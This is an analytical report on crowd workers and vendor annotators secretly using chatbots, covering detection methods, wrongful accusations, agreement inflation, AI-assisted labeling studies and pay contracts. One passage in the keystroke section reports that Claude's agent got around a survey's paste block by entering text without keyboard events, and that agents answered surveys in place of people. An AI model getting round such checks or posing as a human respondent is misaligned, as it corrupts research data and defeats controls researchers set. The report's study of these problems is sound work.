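These rules flagged 4 of 50 people on Prolific (8%) and 41 of 49 on Mechanical Turk (83.7%). With only 50 people, the true Prolific rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 19%. The 49 Mechanical Turk accounts may not belong to 49 separate people, since about 41% of the participants there had closely related internet addresses, while nobody on Prolific did. *Is Crowdsourcing a Puppet Show?* (2025) estimated that 33% to 56% of accounts in two other Mechanical Turk studies were probably "puppets", meaning that one operator controlled several of them by hand.

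Xu and Malkin's attempts to prevent AI use had mixed results. They asked a new group of 50 people on Prolific not to use AI, and their rules flagged none of them, compared with four earlier, but that difference could easily be chance. On Mechanical Turk, they disabled copying and pasting for 51 people and estimated that at least 27.5% used AI, down from 83.7%. Part of that drop must come from losing the paste records that had identified most of the AI users before. In addition, about 29% of the Mechanical Turk group gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policy.

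Prolific paid for a larger study of a narrower question, whether AI agents complete entire surveys by themselves. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that Prolific's detection tool flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and about 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. The flagged responses were worse than the ones chatbots gave in a comparison, so the lead author suspects they came from older scripted bots. Sean Westwood, a political scientist who had shown that chatbots could get through such surveys, objected that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and that outsiders cannot test its tool. The study also doesn't cover people who take the survey themselves but have a chatbot write some of the answers.

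Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, asked 155 researchers what they had seen in their own projects. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 44 had noticed AI use. That figure doesn't show how many workers used AI, since a researcher who found one AI-written answer counts the same as one who found hundreds. It also misses any use that researchers failed to notice. Among those with more than five years' experience, 60% had noticed AI use. Nine of the 155 respondents said they had used generative AI to fill in parts of the survey itself, which the instructions did not forbid.

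These people were all survey participants or research subjects, and none of the figures is an estimate for a vendor workforce. Vendor annotators may do similar tasks for weeks, which makes shortcuts more tempting, but they risk losing a job rather than $1.25.

### Dismissals among OpenAI's contractors

Cox reported in September 2026 that vendors had dismissed several people working on OpenAI projects for using AI. One contractor called it "pretty much the one thing that will get you kicked off ASAP". Another admitted using AI and shared what they said was a termination letter, in which their employer cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. That person said they had needed "a little boost" and felt no joy in the job.

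Two of the contractors had worked for Mercor. The company said its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects, that it invests heavily in detecting misuse, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used them.

The report establishes that undisclosed AI use happens in this workforce, but it gives no rate. The closest it comes is one contractor's remark that "tons" of people had been caught in a group of thousands, which might mean 1% or 20%. Any count of dismissals would also miss people who were never caught and include anyone a reviewer had wrongly suspected.

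An internal document told reviewers how to look for AI use. It prohibited GPTZero, a commercial program for detecting AI-written text, and every similar tool, on the grounds that they "are not reliable". Reviewers could not use AI in their own work, including the writing assistant Grammarly and AI translation. The document told them to judge the overall pattern instead of a single clue, and not to tell annotators what had made them suspicious, since that would help people hide their AI use.

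Reviewers look for signs such as repeated words, heavy use of dashes and very fast work. In the projects' Slack channels, contractors post examples and ask each other, "Is this AI?" One of them told Cox that the answer is usually yes. Those judgments may be right, but reviewers who never learn which of their suspicions were mistaken have little chance to improve.

### What text detectors catch

By late 2026, calling all detectors unreliable was too sweeping. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, author, tested detectors on about 36,000 documents. Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon each caught 97% of the texts that AI had written entirely. On 9,687 English texts by people, Pangram raised no false alarms and Gemini raised one. (One of the researchers works for Pangram.)

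Those documents averaged 751 words, though, and annotators often write much less. In Xu and Malkin's survey, even the suspected AI answers to one open question had a median length of 31 words. *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence* (2024) had warned that answers to open survey questions are often too short for automatic detection.

Detectors also struggle with text that a person wrote and AI then revised. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, had a Gemini model rewrite published research abstracts in several ways, then put every version through a "humanizer", a program that disguises AI writing. For the 306 abstracts from 2013–15, before such models existed, an earlier version of Pangram and GPTZero flagged these shares:

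| Text | Pangram 3.2 | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstract | 0% | 0% |
| Original abstract, reworded by AI | 64% | 38% |
| New abstract, written by AI from the article | 97% | 84% |
| All AI versions, after the humanizer | 1.5% | 4% |

Someone who writes a critique and has a chatbot polish it is therefore much more likely to be caught than someone who copies a chatbot's critique and disguises it. The polishing prompt asked for better and more human-sounding prose, which goes beyond fixing grammar, so lighter corrections might trigger fewer flags.

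A detector's false-positive rate also depends on which results a laboratory counts as AI use. Detectors often have a "mixed" category for text that seems partly AI-written. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero on essays written before ChatGPT's release. GPTZero rarely labeled them "AI", but counting "mixed" labels and low-confidence results as well raised its false-positive rate about tenfold.

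An annotator can also take a chatbot's verdict and explain it in their own words. Desai and colleagues tested whether models could detect this kind of AI use in stories that people had written from a model's ideas. On a small sample, Claude Fable 5.2 recognized the ideas as AI-generated 98% of the time, Claude Opus 5.5 64% and Gemini 4 Argon 30%. A story's plot and characters may reveal that its ideas came from a model, so AI use would probably be harder to detect in a two-sentence critique.

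### Timing, keystrokes and reviewers' judgment

Of the 44 researchers who had noticed AI use, 28 cited unusually quick completion as a sign. But the people Xu and Malkin suspected of using AI took a median of about ten minutes on the survey, compared with about six for everyone else. The difference was not statistically significant, but it doesn't support the idea that AI users finish early. Copying questions into another window and bringing back the answers takes time. Someone who finishes impossibly fast probably hasn't read the material, whether or not they used a chatbot.

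Paste records are more direct evidence, but they can wrongly flag people who draft answers in another program and miss AI users who retype the chatbot's text or use a browser extension. Xu and Malkin had no independent record of who had used AI, so they could not measure how often their rules were wrong. Counting tab switches matched their suspicions for 79.9% of participants, only slightly better than the 77% they would have matched by flagging nobody.

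*Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) recommends more detailed logs of how long people hold each key, how often they use backspace, and whether they try to paste when pasting is disabled. It argues that AI agents have difficulty imitating human typing rhythms consistently. Xu and Malkin tested three agents in February 2026. Perplexity's agent pasted its answers and got stuck when they disabled pasting. Claude's agent bypassed the paste block by entering text without any keyboard events, though the missing events were a clue that an AI was answering. It also refused to take the survey in all 30 attempts when the instructions asked for unaided human answers.

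Logging annotators' activity is also a form of surveillance. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *AI startup Mercor sued over hiring practices and contractors data handling* describes at least seven class-action lawsuits that followed a data breach. Plaintiffs allege that Mercor monitored contractors' computers and shared the data with clients, and that the breach exposed screenshots from those computers. Even this monitoring would miss an annotator who photographs two answers with a phone, asks a chatbot which is better, and selects that answer.

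Vendors that forbid detectors depend on reviewers' judgment. In the 2024 questionnaire study, students familiar with computer science correctly identified who had written a text about 76% of the time. Xu and Malkin's two raters did fairly well, and 80% of the participants they suspected had also triggered the other rules. But they cleared 11 people who had triggered those rules and suspected six who had not.

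The instruction to judge an overall pattern makes sense given this error rate. If a reviewer is right about each text 76% of the time and the errors are independent, the majority verdict on nine texts by the same annotator will be right about 96% of the time. But the errors are unlikely to be independent, because an honest annotator who writes formal, tidy prose with plenty of dashes will look suspicious in all nine.

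### Wrongful accusations

The share of accusations that are wrong depends on how many annotators use AI, as well as on the detection method. Prolific's *Authenticity checks* reports a false-positive rate of 0.6% for the company's test for AI-assisted answers, which examines more than 15 behaviors. Suppose a vendor gives 10,000 annotators a test that has the same false-positive rate and catches 90% of those who use AI. If 8% of the annotators use AI, the test correctly flags 720 people and wrongly flags about 55. If only 1% use AI, it correctly flags 90 and wrongly flags about 59, so about two in five accusations are false.

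As with weekly gold-question tests, the risk of a false flag grows with repeated testing. If each test is independent, an honest annotator tested 100 times has a 45% chance of at least one false flag. In practice, the flags would probably fall repeatedly on a smaller group whose habits resemble AI use, such as people who draft in another program, and their chance of being flagged would be higher.

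A similar pattern may exist in text detection. In Karr and colleagues' study, Pangram flagged 27% of theology abstracts and 2% of chemistry abstracts from 2023–25. Theologians may use AI more, but the detectors' scores also rose with long words and academic vocabulary. The lawyers and scholars whom vendors hire for their expertise are likely to write this way. Karr and colleagues also worry about people working in a second language, who may use AI only to translate or tidy their own ideas.

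People accused of using AI can lose pay and future work. Of the 44 researchers who had noticed AI use, 17 rejected submissions, 17 blocked workers, and seven withheld payment, often based on style or speed. Rejections also lower crowd workers' approval ratings, which they need to keep high to get more work. Xu and Malkin, for example, recruited only people with ratings above 98%, so two rejections in 100 tasks would have excluded someone. A vendor's annotator can lose their job. If the reviewer follows the leaked instructions and doesn't explain the suspicion, the annotator also has no specific claim to respond to.

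Asking annotators whether they used AI is a poor alternative to detection. In the 2023 Prolific experiment, 31 workers had finished implausibly fast or pasted in fragments of ChatGPT's interface, and only 11 of them admitted using it. Karr and colleagues recommend combining any detector score with drafts, revision histories and the writer's account of the work. A reviewer could ask an annotator about a few recent judgments. This takes time, but it also tests whether the annotator read the answers, as the laboratory is paying them to do.

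### How a shared tool inflates agreement

Preference labels contain no prose to examine, so a laboratory may turn to agreement between annotators, which a shared chatbot can inflate.

Suppose annotators choose correctly 80% of the time and make independent errors, so that two of them agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of items. Now suppose that 30% of all labels, scattered at random, come from one chatbot that is also 80% accurate and always gives the same answer to the same item. Both labels come from the chatbot on 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of items, and those always match. On the other 91%, agreement is still 68%:

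$$P(\text{agree}) = 0.09 \times 1 + 0.91 \times 0.68 \approx 0.71$$

Agreement has risen from 68% to about 71%, with no gain in accuracy. A laboratory that assumed errors were independent would estimate from this agreement that accuracy was 82%. Majority votes would become less accurate, because two copied labels share the same errors and can outvote an honest one.

| Labels from the chatbot | Agreement between two annotators | Accuracy estimated from agreement | True accuracy of one label | True accuracy of a majority of three |
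|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| 30% | 71% | 82% | 80% | 88% |
| 60% | 80% | 88% | 80% | 83% |
| All | 100% | 100% | 80% | 80% |

A three-point rise in agreement is small enough that a vendor could attribute it to better training. If the chatbot were more accurate than the annotators, copying its answers would improve individual labels, but the rise in agreement would still overstate the improvement.

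Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, propose a way to discount this kind of agreement. The laboratory first uses a popular chatbot to label some of the items, then groups those items by the chatbot's label, A or B. Within each group, it measures how often an annotator agrees with a colleague on the same item, and subtracts how often the annotator's label on one item matches the colleague's label on a different item.

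In the 80% example, two honest annotators agree on 68% of the items that the chatbot labeled A. Their labels on two different items from that group match about 56% of the time, because both annotators choose A more often than B. An honest annotator's score is the difference, about 12 points. Someone who copies the chatbot chooses A on every item in the group, so they match an honest colleague 68% of the time whether the items are the same or different, and they score zero. Someone who guesses at random also scores zero. An otherwise honest annotator who copies a random 30% of labels scores about 8 points.

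Zhang, Pang and colleagues tested the idea on two sets of subjective labels and five kinds of language model, mixing simulated cheaters' answers with real workers' answers. It was the most robust method they compared on mixed crowds. But the laboratory has to guess roughly which chatbot people are using, and answers copied from different runs or models can still share errors that the laboratory's own sample does not remove. Someone who judges an item carefully and then decides whether to defer to the chatbot is also harder to catch than someone who just copies.

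Like Dawid and Skene's method, this one needs at least two people to label the same items. It measures only what an annotator adds to the chatbot's answers, so a careful annotator who always reached the chatbot's answer independently would score zero, just like one who copied it.

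## AI assistance that the lab permits

Some projects allow AI tools that annotators on other projects are dismissed for using. A laboratory that permits AI help knows about it and can decide what the annotator sees and when. In one common arrangement, a model proposes a label and a person confirms or corrects it. In another, a model criticizes an answer before a person rates it. Laboratories can also have a model label the items on which it is confident and people label the rest. *RLTHF* (2025) describes a version of this for preference data, in which a language model labels everything first and people correct only the pairs that look hard to label.

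Whether the help is good depends on what the label is for. Suppose an annotator adopts the model's suggestion without thinking on a fraction *d* of the items, and judges the others as they would have done alone. If the annotator alone is right with probability *q* and the model with probability *m*, then

$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-d)\,q + d\,m$$

With *q* at 80%, *m* at 90% and *d* at 0.5, accuracy rises to 85%, and deferring raises accuracy whenever the model is more accurate than the rater. But if the item is a matter of taste on which 80% of people prefer answer A, and the model suggests A, the same *d* makes 90% of the labels A. The minority's share of the labels falls from 20% to 10%, and a better model would not prevent this.

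### Skywork's annotators with and without tools

The AI company Skywork allowed its annotators a great deal of help. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, describe how the company sorted through 40 million existing preference pairs, nearly all of which contained text written by language models. Fewer than 20 trained annotators, some of them the researchers themselves, produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months. That comes to roughly 100,000 labels, so machines had to do most of the sorting:

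1. Language models wrote notes on each pair, including whether the preference was objective, how controversial it was, and a guideline for judging it.
2. Annotators used these notes to label a "gold" set. They could consult search engines and AI assistants, and had to use a search engine for fact-checking, but could not leave the judgment entirely to a model.
3. The team trained a reward model on machine-labeled pairs, tested it on the gold set, and looked for unlabeled pairs similar to the ones it got wrong.
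4. Several language models labeled those new pairs, with similar human-labeled pairs in the prompt as examples.

After eight rounds, the team processed the remaining tens of millions of pairs without human labeling. It checked their labels against reward models, one of which was trained only on human-verified pairs, and kept 26 million pairs in all.

To compare ways of labeling, the researchers had the gold set labeled again under different conditions and measured agreement with the original labels:

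| Who labeled | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People alone | 81% | 76% |
| People with language models | 87% | 77% |
| People with language models, plus similar human-labeled examples | 93% | 84% |

AI tools added six points on "objective" pairs, which have uncontroversial labels, but only one point on "subjective" pairs, on which people might reasonably disagree.

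These percentages measure agreement with the original labels, not accuracy. The original labelers had AI tools, so anyone who worked the same way was more likely to reproduce their labels, including the mistakes. This may explain some of the six points.

A second test avoids this problem by training reward models on the labels and scoring them on outside benchmarks. The starting model averaged 71.0. Labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the average to 71.4, adding the machine-written notes raised it to 72.1, and allowing the full set of tools raised it to 74.2. The three batches of pairs had differed by up to 0.6 points before labeling, so the first gain could be noise, but the gain with the full set of tools is too large to be noise. In a separate test, filtering by language models alone added 0.1 points.

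Several of the benchmarks test correctness, though, and one, RMB, was built from GPT-4's ratings, which people then verified. The result is therefore better evidence about factual and technical pairs than about taste. Liu, Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that making annotators follow a guideline for each pair may lose minority preferences. On subjective pairs, the model that wrote the guideline had already influenced the label before the annotator opened any tool.

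### CriticGPT

The best-known study of AI critics is OpenAI's *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), which describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to write critiques of code. Models have improved greatly since, but the study remains unusual because its reviewers came from the contractor pool that produced ChatGPT's training data.

The researchers needed bugs whose location they knew, so they paid contractors to insert subtle ones into code that ChatGPT had written. The contractors described each bug as if they had caught it in a review, and were asked to check that an AI critic missed it at least once in three tries. Reviewers with a median of five years' Python experience then spent about 50 minutes on each example. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the reviewers did. McAleese and colleagues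 think this was mainly because the reviewers made fewer comments, and secondly because they knew too little about particular subjects, such as individual Python libraries. Inserted bugs differ from the ones models make themselves, so the models' advantage might be larger or smaller on ordinary work.

The paper's abstract reports that annotators preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time on naturally occurring bugs. OpenAI's summary gives the same figure for a different comparison, CriticGPT's critiques against ChatGPT's.

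The critics also invented bugs and raised petty complaints much more often than people did. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but contained more false ones, and the researchers did not know which balance would be best for training. Contractors who received a prefilled critique mostly kept its comments unchanged or deleted them, and seldom added their own. They helped mainly by removing false or petty comments, and the resulting critiques were more complete than those people wrote alone and had fewer invented bugs than those the model wrote alone.

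OpenAI also ran CriticGPT on answers in ChatGPT's training data that an annotator had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, contractors reviewed the answer alongside the critique, and in 24% of cases they said the problem substantially lowered the rating. When contractors re-rated "flawless" answers without critiques, the rating fell substantially for only 6%. The comparison is uneven because CriticGPT had selected suspicious answers for the first group, and a confident critique may also have led some contractors to give a lower rating. Selecting suspicious answers is still useful for an audit.

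McAleese and colleagues warn that critics could remove some human biases but introduce new, consistent ones that make training worse. They considered it too expensive to compare models trained with and without critic-assisted labels. OpenAI has since applied the idea to its own software. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025) reports that a review model checks every code change proposed inside the company and that over 80% of developers' reactions are positive. A positive reaction does not show that the review was right, and Trębacz warns of a new risk, that developers will rely on the model too much.

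### Evidence and verdicts

A critique points to something the annotator can check, while a suggested label may give them nothing to check. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, compared these kinds of help at Google DeepMind. Raters from Prolific judged whether 1,918 sentences written by Gemini were accurate. An AI fact-checker with a search engine was right about 87.7% of them, and a majority vote of raters about 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time and people 71.3%. Giving people those sentences and leaving the rest to the model raises overall accuracy by

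$$\frac{280}{1918} \times (71.3 - 60.5) \approx 1.6 \text{ points}$$

to 89.3%. Accuracy reached 91.3% when raters could also see the fact-checker's search results and the evidence it had quoted. Practice may explain part of that second gain, since more experienced raters later brought the total to 90.3% without help.

Showing raters only the fact-checker's evidence raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the fact-checker was right, and did not lower it where the fact-checker was wrong. When raters also saw its reasoning and verdict, they did better where it was right and worse where it was wrong, with no significant gain overall. In the later round, evidence alone no longer helped, and adding the reasoning, verdict and confidence made raters less accurate than working alone.

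Two studies from 2026 tried similar methods on a wider range of questions, with less success. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani et al., 2026) reports a gain of only 0.4 points from dividing the work between people and GPT-5-mini. People were right and the model wrong on just 8.9% of the questions, and the model's confidence was little help in identifying those questions. Where the model was least confident, showing people its two most likely answers raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, mainly because they adopted correct suggestions. The model's own accuracy on these questions was about the same, at 37.7%.

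Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgments from 416 Prolific raters on 3,957 safety-related items with reliable answers. Unaided majorities were right on 36.7% of the items that a Claude Sonnet model got wrong. When raters saw three candidate answers from Sonnet, that fell to 20.6%. There was a similar fall, from 36.2% to 21.8%, when Gemini helped raters by breaking the task into smaller questions. Overall accuracy changed little (62.5% unaided, 61.7% and 64.5% with help), because raters did better where the model was right. A laboratory that looked only at overall accuracy would therefore have missed that people's corrections of Sonnet's mistakes fell from about 13 to 7 in every 100 items. This comparison was not designed as a controlled experiment, so differences between the groups of raters could explain some of the change.

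People can accept a wrong suggestion even when the right answer is on the screen. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed 2,784 Prolific workers tables from company reports. Each table came with a figure for the company's emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted. Workers caught 82% of the figures with altered digits and about 77% of those copied from the wrong cell, but only 31% of the errors they had to apply the task's rules to spot. Everyone saw suggestions, so the experiment does not show how workers would have done without them.

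Half of the workers had to type in the correct value whenever they rejected a suggestion. They rejected fewer suggestions than the other workers, so they accepted more errors but also more correct values. A project that asks for a written explanation only when an annotator disagrees with the model creates the same incentive to agree.

### Suggestions on matters of opinion

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested AI suggestions on a labeling task with several defensible answers. They recruited 410 annotators on Prolific to label excerpts from community conversations, using lists of themes that local organizations had drawn up. The main set was 200 excerpts from New York discussions about Covid-19, with 20 possible labels and five annotators for each excerpt. Some annotators worked without suggestions. Others saw GPT-4's suggested labels as a list, as a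 list marked as AI-generated, or already highlighted on the form.

Without suggestions, 40% of the labels that GPT-4 would have suggested were chosen by a majority of annotators. With suggestions, the figure was 81–87%, depending on the format. Telling annotators that the suggestions came from AI did not prevent this influence. The suggestions did not save time, although the assisted groups had to answer an extra question about how helpful they were. Annotators felt more confident with suggestions and did no worse on questions that checked their understanding of the task.

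The new labels changed what a researcher would conclude about the community. When annotators worked unaided, a majority found people "basing decisions on data" in 4 excerpts. When they had seen GPT-4's list, a majority found it in 19. The new labels also made GPT-4 look much better. Its average F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a model misses labels or adds wrong ones, was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the labels it had helped produce. Llama 3.1 rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way. A laboratory that tested a model on labels the model had helped produce would partly be comparing the model with its own output.

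Some of the shift may have been an improvement. With 20 labels to consider, people can overlook one that fits, and a suggestion may remind them of it. The experiment cannot show whether suggestions reminded people or persuaded them, because nobody saw deliberately poor suggestions. Schroeder and colleagues note that experts might resist suggestions better than crowd workers.

The case for assistance is therefore strong when an answer can be checked and the annotator receives something to check it with. Shi and colleagues' results suggest that the case is weaker when the annotator receives only a verdict, even on factual questions. On matters of opinion, suggestions may suit annotators hired to apply the lab's judgment, but they distort evidence of what people think. Suggestions also raise agreement between annotators, as happens when annotators secretly use the same chatbot.

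### Records that separate checking from deference

Overall accuracy cannot show whether annotators checked the model's suggestions or just accepted them. Suppose two annotators are each right 80% of the time alone, and the model is right 90% of the time. One checks every suggestion, and the other accepts half of them unread:

| | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator who checks | 95% correct | 80% correct | 93.5% |
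| Annotator who defers on half | 90% correct | 40% correct | 85% |

Both have improved on the 80% they scored alone, but the second now misses most of the model's errors. To see the difference, the laboratory has to attach wrong suggestions to some gold questions and record how often each annotator accepts them. Beck and colleagues call accepting a wrong suggestion *undercorrection* and changing a right one *overcorrection*.

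Matters of taste have no wrong suggestions, but a laboratory can show A as the suggestion to some annotators and B to others, at random. If a fraction *p* would choose A unaided, then

$$P(A \mid \text{A suggested}) - P(A \mid \text{B suggested}) = [(1-d)p + d] - (1-d)p = d$$

If 90% choose A when the model suggests A and 40% choose A when the model suggests B, then *d* is 0.5 and the unaided preference for A is 0.4/0.5, or 80%. The lab should keep these test labels out of its training data.

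For ordinary work, the useful records are:

- the exact suggestion or critique, the model version, and how the screen displayed it;
- the annotator's label before and after seeing it;
- the searches, sources and code that the annotator used to check it;
- labels for a random sample of items from annotators who had no help.

Shi and colleagues propose asking annotators for a judgment before showing them the model's advice, though they did not test this. The extra step takes time, and annotators who expect help may click carelessly the first time, so the first label needs its own gold questions. The lab can then compare each annotator's labels from before and after the advice. The tool is helping annotators check facts if most changes on factual items go from wrong to right, with a source to support them. If labels on matters of taste move toward whatever the model suggested, it is replacing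 the annotators' opinions.

When a model labels the easy items, the laboratory also needs human labels on a random sample of them. In Jain and colleagues' study, the fact-checker made about 236 errors, of which only about 111 were in the 280 sentences that went to people. The other 125 or so, more than half, were in sentences the fact-checker was confident about, so no rater would have seen them under that division of work.

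## Pay, contracts and supervision in vendor workforces

A laboratory can record whether annotators check a model's suggestions, but it can't see how carefully they work. Careful work takes effort from the annotator, who decides how much to make, while the laboratory gets most of the benefit. Economists call this problem moral hazard. Liu and colleagues also list exhaustion and lack of expertise as causes of annotation errors, and they don't blame bad intentions. But they expect that without any monitoring, people will save effort by labeling at random.

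Paying per task makes the temptation to guess stronger. Suppose a vendor pays $1 for each comparison. An annotator who reads both answers takes four minutes and earns $15 an hour, while one who guesses takes one minute and earns $60. Refusing to pay for wrong labels would not reverse this, even if the vendor could identify them all. The guesser would be right half the time and earn $30 an hour, while a careful annotator with 90% accuracy would earn $13.50. The vendor would also have to deduct money for mistakes. If each wrong label went unpaid and led to a $1 deduction, the guesser would earn nothing on average and the careful annotator would earn $12 an hour.

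Hourly pay removes the reward for speed but doesn't reward care. It also gives vendors a reason to set time limits, which bring back the pressure to rush.

### Bonuses and proportional pay

Liu and colleagues treat the contract as a game with two moves. The company announces how pay will depend on a sample of checked items. The annotator then chooses a careful share η, the fraction of items to judge with real attention, to maximize

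$$U = G(w) - E(\eta)$$

Here *G*(*w*) is how much the annotator values a payment of *w*, and *E*(η) is how burdensome the annotator finds the effort. Each extra dollar is worth a little less to the annotator than the one before, so the annotator is risk-averse and would prefer a certain $100 to a coin toss between nothing and $200. Each further increase in care is at least as burdensome as the last. The company's payoff is the value of the data minus the payment.

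If the company could observe the annotator's effort, η, it would specify the level it wanted and pay a fixed wage that covered the effort and matched the annotator's other options. But it sees only the results of *n* checks, such as repeated items or comparisons with an expert, so a fixed wage would give the annotator no reason to be careful. Tying pay to the checks provides a reason, but it also makes pay depend partly on luck, which a risk-averse annotator will accept only for higher average pay. This extra pay accounts for most of what the company loses by not observing η directly.

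The researchers compare two simple contracts. One pays a base salary plus a bonus for passing a test. The other is linear, meaning that pay rises in proportion to the share of checks that the annotator passes. As the number of checks grows, the losses shrink at different rates:

$$\text{Loss}_{\text{bonus}} \propto \frac{1}{\sqrt{n \log n}} \qquad\qquad \text{Loss}_{\text{linear}} \propto \frac{1}{n}$$

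They also prove that no contract of any form can improve on the 1/*n* rate. If the loss with 100 checks counts as 100% for each contract, the formulas give:

| Checked items | Loss under a bonus | Loss under linear pay |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 100% |
| 400 | 44% | 25% |
| 10,000 | 7% | 1% |

The theorems cover only how fast the losses shrink, so they don't establish which contract is cheaper for a vendor that makes 20 checks.

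Linear pay works well because good and bad luck average out over many items. A bonus improves more slowly as questions are added because it motivates mainly the people near the pass mark. On a test with 100 gold questions and a pass mark of 80, an annotator who improves from 78% to 82% accuracy raises the chance of a bonus from about 37% to about 75%. But someone with 90% accuracy already passes 99.9% of the time and gains almost nothing by reaching 95%. A company that wants 90% accuracy therefore has to set the pass mark high enough that people at that level still sometimes fail. Because the risk of failing keeps them careful, extra questions reduce that risk only slowly.

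Earlier economic work had found that the loss under a bonus shrinks much faster, at an exponential rate. That result applies when people choose among a few fixed levels of effort, such as full care or none, which are easy to tell apart. Liu and colleagues allow annotators to be slightly less careful, and a drop from 80% to 79% is much harder to detect with a test.

The type of check matters as much as the number. In their model, an annotator passes each check with probability (1 + *c*η)/2, where *c* measures how strongly the result depends on care. With the values used earlier for these checks, *c* is 0.9 for repeated items and 0.2 for expert audits. The amount that one check reveals about η, called its Fisher information, is

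$$I = \frac{c^2}{1 - c^2\eta^2}$$

and the loss under linear pay is proportional to 1/(*In*). At a careful share of 0.8, *I* is about 1.68 for a repeated item and 0.041 for an expert audit. The company would need about 41 times as many expert audits for the same result.

Suppose that working carefully on a share η of items costs an annotator the equivalent of 50η² dollars a week, or $32 when η is 0.8. Raising η from there by one percentage point costs about 80 cents. This raises the expected rate at which the annotator gives repeated items the same label by 0.45 points, so the company has to pay about $1.78 per point to cover the cost. It raises agreement with an expert by only 0.1 points, so the company has to pay $8 per point if it uses that measure instead. With 100 checks, luck alone would typically move the annotator's weekly pay by about $6 if pay is based on repeated items and by nearly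 $40 if it is based on expert audits.

Under repeated items, though, someone who copied a chatbot would collect almost the full amount.

If annotators cared only about their average pay, and not about how much it varied by chance, a linear contract would work as well as perfect observation, even with a single check. But people who need next week's pay for rent probably also care about that variation.

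### Dismissal and projects that close

The model covers one contract for a fixed number of items. It assumes that the company knows the annotator's preferences well enough to predict their response to any offer, that the annotator is equally careful on every item, and that the checks are independent. It leaves out dismissal and future work, although vendors commonly punish bad work by removing people from projects.

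The threat of dismissal can work like a bonus, but only if the job is worth keeping. Suppose care costs the annotator $32 a week, as before, and careless work raises the weekly risk of dismissal by five percentage points. Suppose also that the job is worth $100 a week more than the annotator's best alternative. With 20 weeks left in the project, dismissal would cost the annotator $2,000, so the added risk costs $100 on average and the annotator does better to be careful. With only four weeks left, the added risk costs $20, which is less than the $32 cost of care, so the annotator does better to be careless.

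Annotators often can't tell how long a project will last. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese translation of an article from The Verge, describes a writer, identified by the pseudonym Katya, who had lost content-marketing work to AI. Mercor hired Katya to write prompts, model answers and grading criteria for an unnamed client, and required a background check and computer monitoring software. The project stopped two days after Katya started, and a supervisor announced a few days later that it was canceled. Katya had been counting on the pay to rent an apartment.

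Mercor's next offer reached Katya on a Sunday evening. Katya accepted because the last job had ended so suddenly, had an introductory video call 45 minutes after signing, and worked until too tired to continue. Unstable work can therefore lead people to work longer hours while giving them less reason to try to keep any particular job. Both effects could plausibly lower quality, but the article doesn't measure Katya's accuracy.

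Larger projects have also ended abruptly. *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers*, a repost of a Business Insider report, says that Mercor closed a Meta project called Musen. More than 5,000 people worked on it at its peak, according to two of them. Several contractors had recently heard that it would run until the end of the year. Mercor then offered them a similar project for less money. The company called the information inaccurate but would not say which details it disputed.

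### Paying annotators for agreement

Bonuses and linear pay both need checked items. Peer prediction avoids this need by paying annotators according to how their labels compare with those of colleagues. Paying for simple agreement would fail because everyone could earn the full amount by always choosing answer A.

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, solve this by subtracting the agreement that would have happened anyway. An annotator's average reward is

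$$R = P(\text{match on the same item}) - P(\text{match by chance})$$

The chance term is calculated from how often the two annotators use each label on other items, and the same correction appears in the numerator of kappa. If everyone always chooses A, they match 100% of the time, but the chance term is also 100%, so they earn nothing. Annotators who toss coins also earn nothing. If A is right on half the items and two annotators are each right 90% of the time, they match on 82% of items against 50% by chance, and each earns 0.32. The vendor multiplies these numbers by whatever amount makes careful work worthwhile.

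Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that when everyone else is careful, no annotator can earn more by guessing or by reversing labels. They also prove that no other stable pattern of behavior pays anyone more than they would earn if everyone worked carefully. But they assume that a person who makes no effort does no better than a coin toss, and that annotators don't know whose labels will be compared with theirs.

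A chatbot breaks the assumption about effort. It lets annotators give fairly accurate labels without reading anything, and those who use the same chatbot will match each other without ever communicating. Suppose careful annotators are right 90% of the time and the chatbot 80%, with independent errors, and the chatbot always gives the same answer to the same item. The reward then depends on what colleagues do:

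| Colleagues who copy the chatbot | Reward for careful work | Reward for copying |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| 25% | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 50% | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| All | 0.24 | 0.50 |

Once about 24% of colleagues copy, copying pays better than careful work, even without counting the effort it saves. Each person who switches to copying makes it more attractive to the rest.

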